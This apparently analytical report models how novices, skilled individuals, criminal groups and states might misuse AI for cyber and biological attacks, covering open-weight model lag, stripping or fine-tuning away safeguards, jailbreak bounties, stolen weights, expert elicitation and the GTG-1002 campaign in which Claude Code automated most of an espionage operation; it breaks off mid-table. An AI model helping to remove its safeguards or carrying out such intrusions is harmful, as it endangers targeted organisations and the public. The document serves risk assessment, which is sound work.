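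A developer can also try to outbid attackers for jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for one that worked across its biological and chemical safeguards. A novice with just under $30,000 could in principle pay more, but would then have almost nothing left for materials.

### Open weights as an older model without safeguards

A developer can't fix or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Training a model to refuse still works after release, but users can often reverse it easily. It makes sense to treat an open-weight model as an older closed model with no safeguards at all:

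$$p_{\text{open}}(t, y) \approx p_{\text{pre}}(t, y - L)$$

Here $y$ is the calendar date and $L$ is the lag, the time that the best open models are behind the best closed ones.

Several organisations estimated this lag in 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese model released in June. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that tracks the gap, has the most recent figure.

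| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber / overall | About 4 / 6 months |
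| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

(The CAISI figures are the gaps between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of the closed models it matched.)

All the 2026 figures for hacking fall between 4 and 7 months. The October estimate is at the upper end, so the gap may have stopped narrowing, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, which could easily explain the difference.

The lag also depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about 4 months behind on narrow cyber tasks, but nearly 7 months behind on The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested another Chinese model shortly before its open release. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July, three months after AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that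 runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. The lag is shorter when measured to an open model's first success at an attack than when measured to reliable success.

Open models can improve quickly at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. In the summer, the co-founder of a security company said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at producing working exploits. By late October, Epoch AI had reported that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so Mythos may still have been well ahead. But $1,000 is within a novice's budget, although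 Epoch's researchers ran the model in this case.

According to Lyptus, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model 5.7 months behind can manage tasks about half as long. Lyptus also reports that giving GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million more than tripled its task length, from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open models respond the same way, an attacker could make up for a 5.7-month lag by using less than five times as many tokens.

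The extra tokens may not cost more. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But cheaper tokens don't help an agent that gets stuck, as GLM-5.2 did on The Last Ones after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11.

In November, the Mediafax news report *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, from Romania, described a similar pattern in tests by Vals, an AI evaluation company. A restricted-access OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives in simulated company networks, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Each run cost $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek.

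### Who can run an open model

A novice can download the largest open models but probably can't run them at home. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 2,800 gigabytes of fast memory, far more than any home computer has. A novice would have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model, and the host might monitor its users.

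Someone who wants complete privacy needs a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. For novices who run everything at home, a lag of up to 12 months may be more realistic than 4 to 7 months. Organised groups can rent the hardware for the largest models and should have the shorter lag.

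Some attackers won't need to remove any safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions but never refused during ten tasks that involved developing exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. Those tests didn't measure accuracy, so they don't show how much the answers would help.

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. For biology, an analyst can start with the general-capability lags of 4 and 6 months but should use a wider range.

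### Models trained to do harm

An attacker can improve an open model as well as strip its safeguards. In a $36 experiment, Wei and colleagues showed that small changes can help a hacking agent, but a serious attacker could spend far more.

OpenAI ran a more demanding test in August 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It trained the model to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. The test assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning knowledge and infrastructure, suitable training data and a large compute budget, which fits a state or a very well-funded group much better than a novice. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April and rated below its High threshold in both fields.

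Even OpenAI's own specialists couldn't bring the open model level with a closed one almost four months older. Both models are now out of date, and a newer open model might respond better to the same training. The later tests of GLM-5.2 don't show whether it would, because CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place and AISI didn't try to tune the open models it tested. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An analyst could shorten the lag by a few months for attackers who can train models, and use OpenAI's result as a reason not to shorten it to zero.

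Only the person who trains the altered model needs the skill to do it. A novice who downloads the finished model gets nearly all the benefit, so it can spread through a class of attackers just as a published jailbreak can, except that no developer can patch the copies.

### Vetted accounts, stolen weights and state models

Developers give some organisations access to models with fewer restrictions because safeguards also block legitimate work. For instance, Anthropic aims to block even professional penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems, on its public Fable 5 model. The block is meant to last until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users. SC Media describes two programmes for defenders, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

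Before exempting an organisation from its biological and chemical classifiers, Anthropic manually checks whether the organisation is legitimate and how well it protects its information. A novice would struggle to pass these checks. A skilled individual might already work at an exempt organisation, which would make them an insider in the sense used earlier, and an organised group could recruit that person or steal their login. Anthropic evidently takes this possibility seriously, because it pays outside companies to watch for markets in leaked credentials from exempt organisations, but in 2025 it judged misuse of these exemptions unlikely.

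Anthropic also judged the theft of its model weights unlikely, but this is a developer's assessment of its own defences and covers 2025 models. Theft is most plausible for the state operations that RAND places at OC4 and OC5. An attacker who stole the weights would have the unprotected curve $p_{\text{pre}}$ with no lag. If the attacker then published them, the model would effectively become open-weight and every attacker class could use it.

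State programmes can always download the best open model, so $p_{\text{open}}$ is a reasonable minimum for them. Their access to better models depends on the country. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models that had their developers' system-level safeguards turned off. These were safety tests, but they show that a government can get such access when companies cooperate. A state with leading AI companies might also get models before their public release, which would make its lag negative.

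There is little public evidence about other states. SC Media reports that the founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology called its new system "China's version of Mythos", but this is the company's own claim. Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A state with a strong but not leading AI industry would need roughly that long, if it could use the industry's best models.

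### Choosing between the routes

An attacker who can use several routes will tend to pick the one that helps most. The curve for the class is then at least as high as the best single route:

$$p_k(t) \ge \max_{j \in J_k} p_{k,j}(t)$$

where $J_k$ is the set of routes open to class $k$, including the option of using no AI. It can be higher because attackers may use different models for different parts of the work. It can also be lower for novices who don't know which model is best, so an analyst may prefer to estimate what share of them would choose each route.

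Different attackers may choose different models. Suppose a new closed model would make everyone ten times as fast if it had no safeguards, and the best open model makes them five times as fast. As before, attackers make five requests a day.

| Attacker | New model on the route available | Open model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who loses half a day per request to safeguards | 2.9 times as fast | 5 times | Open model |
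| Someone good at evading safeguards, who loses a tenth of a day | 6.7 times | 5 times | Public service |
| State with the new model without safeguards | 10 times | 5 times | New model |

Releasing the new model doesn't add to what the novice in this table can already do, so stronger safeguards on it wouldn't reduce the risk from the novice. Stronger safeguards would still help against the second attacker. If the delay per request rose from a tenth of a day to a quarter of a day, the new model would make that attacker only 4.4 times as fast, and the open model would become the better choice for them too.

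The comparison also changes with time. If the lag is six months, an open model as good as today's new one will be available halfway through the coming year, and the novice's speedup will rise from five times to ten. A yearly estimate based only on the models available in January will not include this increase.

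## Estimating organised groups and state programmes

Researchers cannot recruit a ransomware gang or an intelligence agency for a trial. Hired professionals could imitate some of their members, but they would lack the tools and contacts that a gang has built up over years, or the secret facilities and legal protection of a state programme. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that nobody can run a realistic trial of OC5 attackers against espionage targets, and that trials can only measure existing AI systems.

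Analysts therefore have to ask specialists to estimate the success curve, study what similar groups and states achieved in the past, or use the curve of a weaker class of attacker as a lower bound. Specialists can give an estimate for any attacker, but their estimates are hard to check. Past cases are real, but there are few, and nearly all predate useful AI. A lower bound is based on measurements, but the true curve may be far above it.

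### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a detailed set of expert estimates in December 2025. Its researchers modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. They favoured attacks that were already common and included only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so their selection can't be used to estimate how often AI makes no difference.

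Each model estimates the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it then does. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK. They kept a step only if failing at it would end the attack, then estimated the chance of passing each step given success at the one before. The chance of success for the whole attack is the product of these chances:

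$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Here $s_i$ is success at step $i$ and $B$ is the AI system's benchmark score. State attackers' methods vary and are often secret, so the researchers kept the steps broad to avoid inventing detail.

The baseline describes attackers whose AI, if they have any, can't solve even the easiest benchmark task in the model. Its figures come from security companies, government agencies, police and news reports, mostly from before attackers widely adopted AI. One expert checked each baseline model. The data are poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures, victims may hide an attack or never notice it, and sources often give different figures for the same statistic.

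The researchers chose two benchmarks from more than 20 to represent the capability of the attacker's AI. Cybench consists of hacking-competition tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them, and the researchers ranked the flaws by difficulty with the help of language models. Experts then estimated each quantity, assuming that the attacker's AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

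Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result known to the researchers came from a model that had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This conversion is rough, since a model that solves a few hard tasks and fails many easy ones may help attackers in quite different ways from one that solves only the easiest. Neither benchmark directly tests social engineering, which is central to several of the attacks.

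### Real experts and simulated ones

SaferAI invited 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one of the nine scenarios, in which an OC3 group attacks a small company with ransomware. Each expert had to produce 50 estimates, covering each quantity at each level of AI. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay in between, and their reasons. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, and revised their estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, compare reasons and answer again. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work, says that estimating a scenario this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

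The experts' discussion suggests that AI may help an organised group less than a test of hacking skill would imply. Some thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is having the money and reputation that gangs want first, rather than the technical work. The LockBit gang, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected AI to save a group a lot of time on finding flaws and writing exploits, but wondered whether the group would risk the attention that many more attacks would bring. Another argument was that AI would mainly help the weaker groups within OC3, since the established ones already have the skills.

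The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. Some were probably overconfident. Experts should usually give a wider range when their estimate is far from everyone else's, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of people. It described five imaginary experts to the model and asked for estimates from each one's point of view, and a real expert reviewed the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more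 than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The simulated estimates are therefore more useful for a success curve than for total damage, because the model's probability estimates were roughly similar to people's. But SaferAI could check this only for an OC3 group attacking a small company. The similarity may not hold for OC4 and OC5, because a language model has much less public information about them to learn from.

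### What the models found

The paper shows the size of most effects only in charts but describes their direction. The table compares attackers who use AI from late 2025 with the baseline.

| Attacker and attack | Chance of success | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: phishing and invoice fraud | Higher | Higher (largest increase) |
| OC2: data theft with bought passwords | No improvement | Higher |
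| OC2: stealing and selling passwords | Higher | Higher |
| OC3: overloading a victim's online services | Higher | Higher |
| OC3: ransomware, small company | Higher | Higher |
| OC3: ransomware, large company | Higher | Lower |
| OC4: sabotage, small power company | Higher | Higher |
| OC4: sabotage, large power company | Higher | Higher |
| OC5: espionage against a weapons maker | No improvement | Lower |

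The researchers also estimated that total risk would be significantly higher with AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks than with the 2025 systems. For sabotage of a large power company, the simulated experts thought that 2025 AI couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits but that the stronger AI probably could.

The lower damage from OC5 espionage is hard to believe. The simulated experts argued that AI might slow an elite agency down or mislead it, but an agency that finds AI unhelpful can stop using it. SaferAI's researchers identify a second cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the average is

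$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the lower and upper limits. Suppose the baseline is most likely 100 attacks a year, with limits of 50 and 600. Its average is 175. If a simulated expert then gives 120 attacks with AI, with limits of 80 and 160, the average is 120. The best guess has risen by 20%, but the average has fallen by 31% because the expert left out the possibility of a very high number.

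Two pairs of scenarios test whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger, better-defended victims. For ransomware, there is little sign of this in the models. More groups attack small companies and successful attacks on them rise a lot, while the number of groups attacking large companies barely changes and their successes rise modestly. For sabotage of power companies, the number of attackers choosing large targets grows more than the number choosing small ones, especially with the stronger AI, but successful attacks still increase less against large targets. AI may therefore encourage states to attack more difficult targets before it makes them much more likely to succeed.

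Across the nine scenarios, AI did not consistently favour either low-level or high-level attackers. This is weak evidence about attacker classes, because the scenarios also differ in target and method. Phishing may have the largest increase because language models were already good at writing personal emails in 2025. An OC3 group might have gained just as much from the same attack. To isolate the effect of the attacker, researchers would have to ask about OC2, OC3 and OC4 attackers using the same method on the same target.

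SaferAI's researchers consider the results illustrative and more useful for comparisons, and they recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't adapt. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI had not yet checked the models against data on real incidents.

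### Asking experts for a curve

SaferAI's models give one chance of success per attack, which is a single point on a success curve. Risk estimates for organised groups need more points because these attackers may keep working for years. An analyst can get them by asking about several lengths of time, for example:

*A criminal group has ten experienced hackers, $1 million a year and no access to the target at the start. It wants to steal a particular company's unreleased designs, and it keeps working for the whole period unless it succeeds or the police stop it. What is the chance that it has succeeded after one month, after six months and after three years?*

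The question needs to specify that the group keeps working, because the persistence distribution already accounts for quitting. It also needs to specify whether arrest counts, which AI system the group has and how well the company defends itself. Otherwise, experts can give very different answers simply because they imagine different defences.

For each period, the expert gives a best estimate and an interval. Defining the interval in advance helps, for instance as having an 80% chance of containing the true value. SaferAI instead let each expert choose a range and then state a confidence level. This may reduce overconfidence, but the analyst has to convert the ranges to a common scale. The table shows invented answers for one expert.

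| Time | Chance of success so far | 80% interval | Chance in this period if the group hasn't yet succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 0.5% to 6% | 2% |
| 6 months | 15% | 5% to 35% | 13% |
| 3 years | 40% | 15% to 70% | 29% |

Experts can use the last column to check their answers. The 29% chance, for example, is the extra 25 percentage points divided by the 85% of groups that haven't succeeded by six months. An expert who thinks 29% is too high for another two and a half years of work should lower the three-year answer.

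Three points are just enough to fit the toy formula from the start of this report. The expert's best estimates give a ceiling of about 43%, less than half a month of preparation and a rate of 0.077 per month. Together, these values imply a 25% chance of success after one year. The ceiling is sensitive to the three-year estimate. If the expert had said 50% instead of 40%, the fitted ceiling would be about 60%. An analyst who cares about programmes that last a decade should ask the expert about ten years directly.

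Each expert should estimate the curve both with and without AI. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, and another thinks AI raises it from 20% to 40%. They agree that AI doubles the chance, but an analyst who took the baseline from the first expert and the figure with AI from the second would see an eightfold rise.

The analyst should also keep each expert's answers together when combining estimates from several experts. In its simulations, SaferAI picks one expert at a time and uses all of that person's estimates. Doing the same with curves preserves real disagreements. If five experts think a group has almost no chance of success and four think it has a 40% chance, their average is about 18%, which none of them believes.

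Analysts can test experts on questions with known answers. Hong and colleagues, for instance, expected far more of their volunteers to succeed than actually did. Researchers could ask experts to predict the results of a similar trial before publication and give more weight to those who predict accurately. This would test estimates about skilled individuals better than estimates about states, because someone can understand laboratory work but know little about how a secret programme operates.

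Asking experts what attackers would do with one specific capability can also help. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, surveyed cyber security experts and skilled forecasters. It asked them how likely it was that at least one attack using a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled if AI made it widely possible to develop "elite exploits", which can spread through common software without anyone clicking on anything. Median expected damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

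For this question, experts estimate only the consequences of an AI system producing such exploits, while testers can measure whether a system produces them. The survey was a small pilot, and GovAI says all its estimates are highly uncertain.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

A past programme provides a real baseline because the people in it had no AI, but it is only one attempt. If a group failed after five years, the formula for trials without successes gives 95% as the highest plausible success rate for groups like it. Three such failures would lower that only to 63%. Past programmes are therefore more useful for learning what held well-funded attackers back than for calculating a success rate.

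The best-known case of a well-funded group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study published by the Center for a New American Security. The group also had its own buildings and members with scientific training. It killed at least seven people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 12 in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its biological attacks aren't known to have killed anyone.

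Aum therefore had two very different success curves. It succeeded within a few years if the outcome is defined as "a death from a chemical weapon", but failed over about five years if the outcome is "a death from a biological weapon". Combining the two as "weapons of mass destruction" would hide this difference, which is probably the most useful lesson of the case.

Aum had money but lacked the right skills. The head of its biological work had trained in virology, but the group mostly worked with bacteria and their toxins. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, found that the bacteria matched a strain used in animal vaccines.

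Aum's organisation also hindered its weapons programmes. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the group's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund them but distorted how they developed and how the group judged them. Secrecy also caused problems. When Aum feared a police raid in early 1995, it destroyed most of its sarin, and it later made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry and at lower purity.

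The Soviet Union had far more resources than Aum. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describe a programme that ran for decades and employed tens of thousands of people, much of it hidden behind civilian research. It produced working weapons, so a success curve for "a state makes a biological weapon" should rise much higher than Aum's. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that even programmes like this one rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent.

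Her explanation is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning it exists only in the habits of people who have done the work. It spreads when colleagues work together for a long time, which secrecy makes difficult by keeping teams apart and limiting what they can discuss. Secrecy also didn't prevent accidents. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

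AI might change the curve by easing some of these obstacles. A group like Aum can't advertise for a specialist in bacteria, but its members could ask a model without telling anyone outside. AI could matter more to a secretive group than to an open laboratory with the same staff, because the laboratory can already ask outside colleagues. AI would probably help less with hands-on skills, or with a leader who doesn't want to hear that the project is failing. No experiment appears to have tested these ideas.

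Analysts can also use past programmes to improve expert estimates. They might describe Aum's money, staff and methods to an expert and ask how many of ten similar groups would have succeeded within five years. This reminds the expert that a well-funded group can fail, but allows for the possibility that Aum was unlucky or unusually badly run.

### A state-linked campaign that used AI

Most past programmes provide no direct evidence about AI. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that scored highest in the study of 832 banned accounts, is an exception. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the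 group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and that Claude Code automated 80% to 90% of the work.

Guru and colleagues give a more detailed account of who did what.

| Claude Code | Human operators |
|---|---|
| Searched for weak points in the targets' public systems | Set the overall direction |
| Exploited a flaw to get inside | Built the software that let Claude act on its own |
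| Explored the network and collected login details | Connected it to existing hacking tools |
| Moved between systems and adapted to unfamiliar ones | Kept control of the most consequential decisions |
| Gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records | Directed the final transfer of the data |

The victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries. But most of the roughly 30 targets apparently were not breached, as Anthropic reported only a small number of successful intrusions. If "a small number" means between two and five, the success rate was between 7% and 17%. Allowing for chance in such a small sample, the true rate for campaigns like this one could be from about 1% to 35%.

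That range is a rough estimate of one point on the success curve of a state-linked attacker using AI. It doesn't measure uplift because nobody knows how the same group would have done without Claude. The group may have chosen difficult targets, and some of its failures might have become successes if Anthropic hadn't cut the campaign short. The campaign is known only because the attackers used Anthropic's service and Anthropic noticed, so a state that ran its own model would leave no such record.

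The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how often the attacks succeeded. Some security experts doubted the figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. If the operators had to do only 10% to 20% of their usual work on each target, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets without being any more likely to succeed against each one.

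Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers dozens more groups of attackers. To place a group on a success curve, an analyst would need to know how many targets it attacked, how long it worked on each and how many attacks reached a defined outcome. Developers could publish these figures in broad ranges without identifying the victims.

### What a developer's judgement adds

Developers sometimes make judgements about well-resourced attackers without such data. Anthropic, for example, said that an unprotected Mythos 5 could significantly help them but didn't cross the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

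The two statements are consistent if the model mainly saves such actors time on work they could already do. That would shift or steepen their curve for known weapons and leave the ceiling for novel weapons much the same. Most of the specialists who rated Mythos Preview earlier in the year thought it saved experts meaningful time, which fits this explanation. But "significantly" could mean a rise from 10% to 12% or from 10% to 50%, so an analyst can't turn Anthropic's judgement into a number.

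The judgement is still useful as a check on other estimates. If an expert panel concludes that a model like Mythos 5 gives a well-funded team no help, the analyst should ask why the panel disagrees with Anthropic, which has tested the model extensively. Anthropic may want to appear careful, but it also wants to sell the model, so its saying that the model could help attackers is somewhat more convincing than a denial would be.

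### Lower bounds from weaker attackers

A well-resourced attacker can often copy whatever a weaker one does. For the same outcome, length of time and access to AI, this suggests

$$p_{\text{state}}(t) \ge p_{\text{group}}(t) \ge p_{\text{individual}}(t)$$

so measurements of people who can take part in trials give a minimum for those who can't. A group can also have several people try separately. If ten people like Hong's volunteers without AI, each with a 6.6% chance of completing the core laboratory tasks, worked independently, the chance that at least one of them would finish is about 50%. A group with ten members of similar ability should do at least that well on those tasks, and probably better if the members help each other.

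This calculation assumes that the group can recognise which member has succeeded and that the members don't all fail for the same reason. If they all rely on the same wrong advice from a model, ten people may do no better than one.

For hacking, tests of AI agents give a more direct estimate of the minimum a state could achieve. A state using a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards should do about as well against an undefended network like Zero Energy as that model did in testing. The state would still need its own skills against a network with an active security team, and the test provides little evidence about those skills.

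Bounds like these are most useful for catching mistakes. If a curve with AI falls below the baseline, as SaferAI's simulated experts implied for the OC5 agency, the analyst should ask the experts again or raise the estimate to the baseline.

### When the better-resourced attacker does worse

The ordering of attacker classes depends on whether effort is measured in money or time. An OC4 operation with a $10 million annual budget spends about $27,000 a day, so $50,000 would last it less than two days. A skilled individual could live on the same amount for a year. The individual's success curve may well start higher when plotted against money, although the state is far ahead after any given number of months. Comparisons between classes should usually use calendar time and treat money as part of the description of the class.

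Larger groups are also harder to keep secret. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 5% chance per year of giving it away, through a mistake or by going to the police. A lone expert has a 5% chance of succeeding technically after three years, while a group of 20 has a 30% chance.

| | Technical success | Stays secret for three years | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone expert | 5% | 86% | 4.3% |
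| Group of 20 | 30% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The group is six times as capable but a third as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, and a disciplined group might do much better. A state can also protect its staff from its own police, so exposure may do it little harm. The ordering therefore seems least reliable for comparing skilled individuals with criminal or terrorist groups, particularly for biological weapons, where the project may have to stay secret for years.

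Access can also let an attacker with fewer resources outperform one with more. An employee who already has the right password may do in an afternoon what takes a criminal group months. A biologist at an approved organisation might have a better AI model than a state whose companies are a year behind. A state could also avoid a foreign developer's model because the developer might notice what it was doing, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

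Weaker attackers sometimes catch up because a stronger attacker's tools leak. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging worms in history. GovAI treats the leak as a natural experiment and concludes that those attackers had mainly lacked the exploits. Publishing a powerful model's weights could help weaker attackers similarly quickly.

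WannaCry also shows that attackers with elite tools can make basic mistakes. According to GovAI, it included an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers tried to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it spread around the world. A state may be capable of far more damage than it wants to cause, so an expert thinking about its intent will give a lower curve than one thinking about its capability. The analyst should ask about intent and capability separately.

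Past success rates can make states look weaker than they are, because states often choose harder targets. Suppose a state agency succeeds against 80% of poorly defended companies and 20% of well-defended ones, while a criminal group succeeds against 50% and 5%. If nine in ten of the state's targets are well defended and nine in ten of the criminals' targets are poorly defended, the state's overall success rate is 26% and the criminals' is about 46%. When the analyst compares the two against the same kind of target, the state has the higher rate in both cases, as expected.

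It makes sense to start with the expected order and let two curves cross only for a specific reason, such as secrecy or access. The order applies only to the curves, which show each attacker's chance of success. A state can have the highest chance and still gain the least from AI, because it already had most of what the model provides.

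## Combining the classes into a risk estimate

Once each class has its own curve, an analyst can add the classes together. The yearly risk is

$$R = \sum_k a_k P_k D_k$$

where $a_k$ is the number of attempts per year by class $k$, $P_k$ is their average success and $D_k$ is the average damage per success. $P_k$ already allows for how long attackers persist. The analyst calculates $R$ with and without the AI system, and the difference is the added risk. Leaving out $D_k$ gives the expected number of successes.

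Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Class | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Expected successes | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.02 → 0.2 | 52% |
| Skilled individuals | 20 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1 → 0.2 | 29% |
| Organised groups | 2 | 5% | 8% | 0.1 → 0.16 | 17% |
| State programmes | 0.1 | 50% | 55% | 0.05 → 0.055 | 1% |
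| Total | 222.1 | | | 0.27 → 0.615 | |

A rate of 0.1 attempts per year means one attempt every ten years. If successes are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year rises from 24% to 46%.

Novices contribute most of the extra successes, but a state programme would probably do far more damage with each success. The next table weights each success by damage, using 1 for novices and 3, 10 and 100 for the other classes.

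| Class | Damage per success | Damage without AI | Damage with AI | Rise | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 11% |
| Skilled individuals | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Organised groups | 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 38% |
| State programmes | 100 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Total | | 6.32 | 7.9 | 1.58 | |

Expected successes more than double, but expected damage rises by only 25%, because states already account for most of the damage. The ranking of classes by their contribution to this rise depends heavily on the damage weights. If a state's success did 200 times the damage of a novice's, states would contribute 48% of the rise, more than groups.

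### Where the inputs come from

Success rates for novices and skilled individuals come from trials, while those for groups and states come from experts, past cases and lower bounds. Damage estimates come from past incidents or from similar events, such as natural epidemics. The number of attempts is usually the weakest input, because many attackers give up early or the police stop them without publicity.

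An analyst can estimate the number of attempts each year by multiplying the number of people in a class by the share who try. The number of people is often fairly easy to find. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated the risk that one to five people acting without a larger organisation cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. To count biologists with laboratory PhDs, Righetti started with about 2,600 new US doctorates a year. He multiplied this by an effective 16 years of graduates, by 0.6 for those who could afford the work and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, which gave nearly 90,000. After comparing this with other sources, he settled on 150,000, with a range from 40,000 to 400,000.

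The share who try is much harder to estimate. For people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), Righetti counted about two cases in 30 years that might have become epidemic plots, which suggests 0.01 attempts per million people per year. The rate at which Americans have tried to assassinate their presidents is about 0.1 per million. Righetti chose 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may also miss most attempts. They list only about eight incidents with the poison ricin in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true rate was above ten a year.

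The number of attempts and the success rate must be based on the same minimum effort. Righetti counts an attempt only if the attacker works for at least a month, then averages the chance of success over everyone who does. He assumes that about half of those still trying give up each time the effort doubles, so about 8% of those who work for a month last a year. When he combines this with experts' and forecasters' estimates of success, people who work for a year or more account for 63% of the expected successes among STEM graduates.

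### A published sum over three classes

Righetti's model is the closest published example of a sum over attacker classes. He compared current risk with the risk in a hypothetical future where a trial shows that AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and where AI also helps with planning. These are his central estimates.

| Class | People | Could make the virus, now → with AI | Attempts per million people per year, now → with AI |
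|---|---|---|---|
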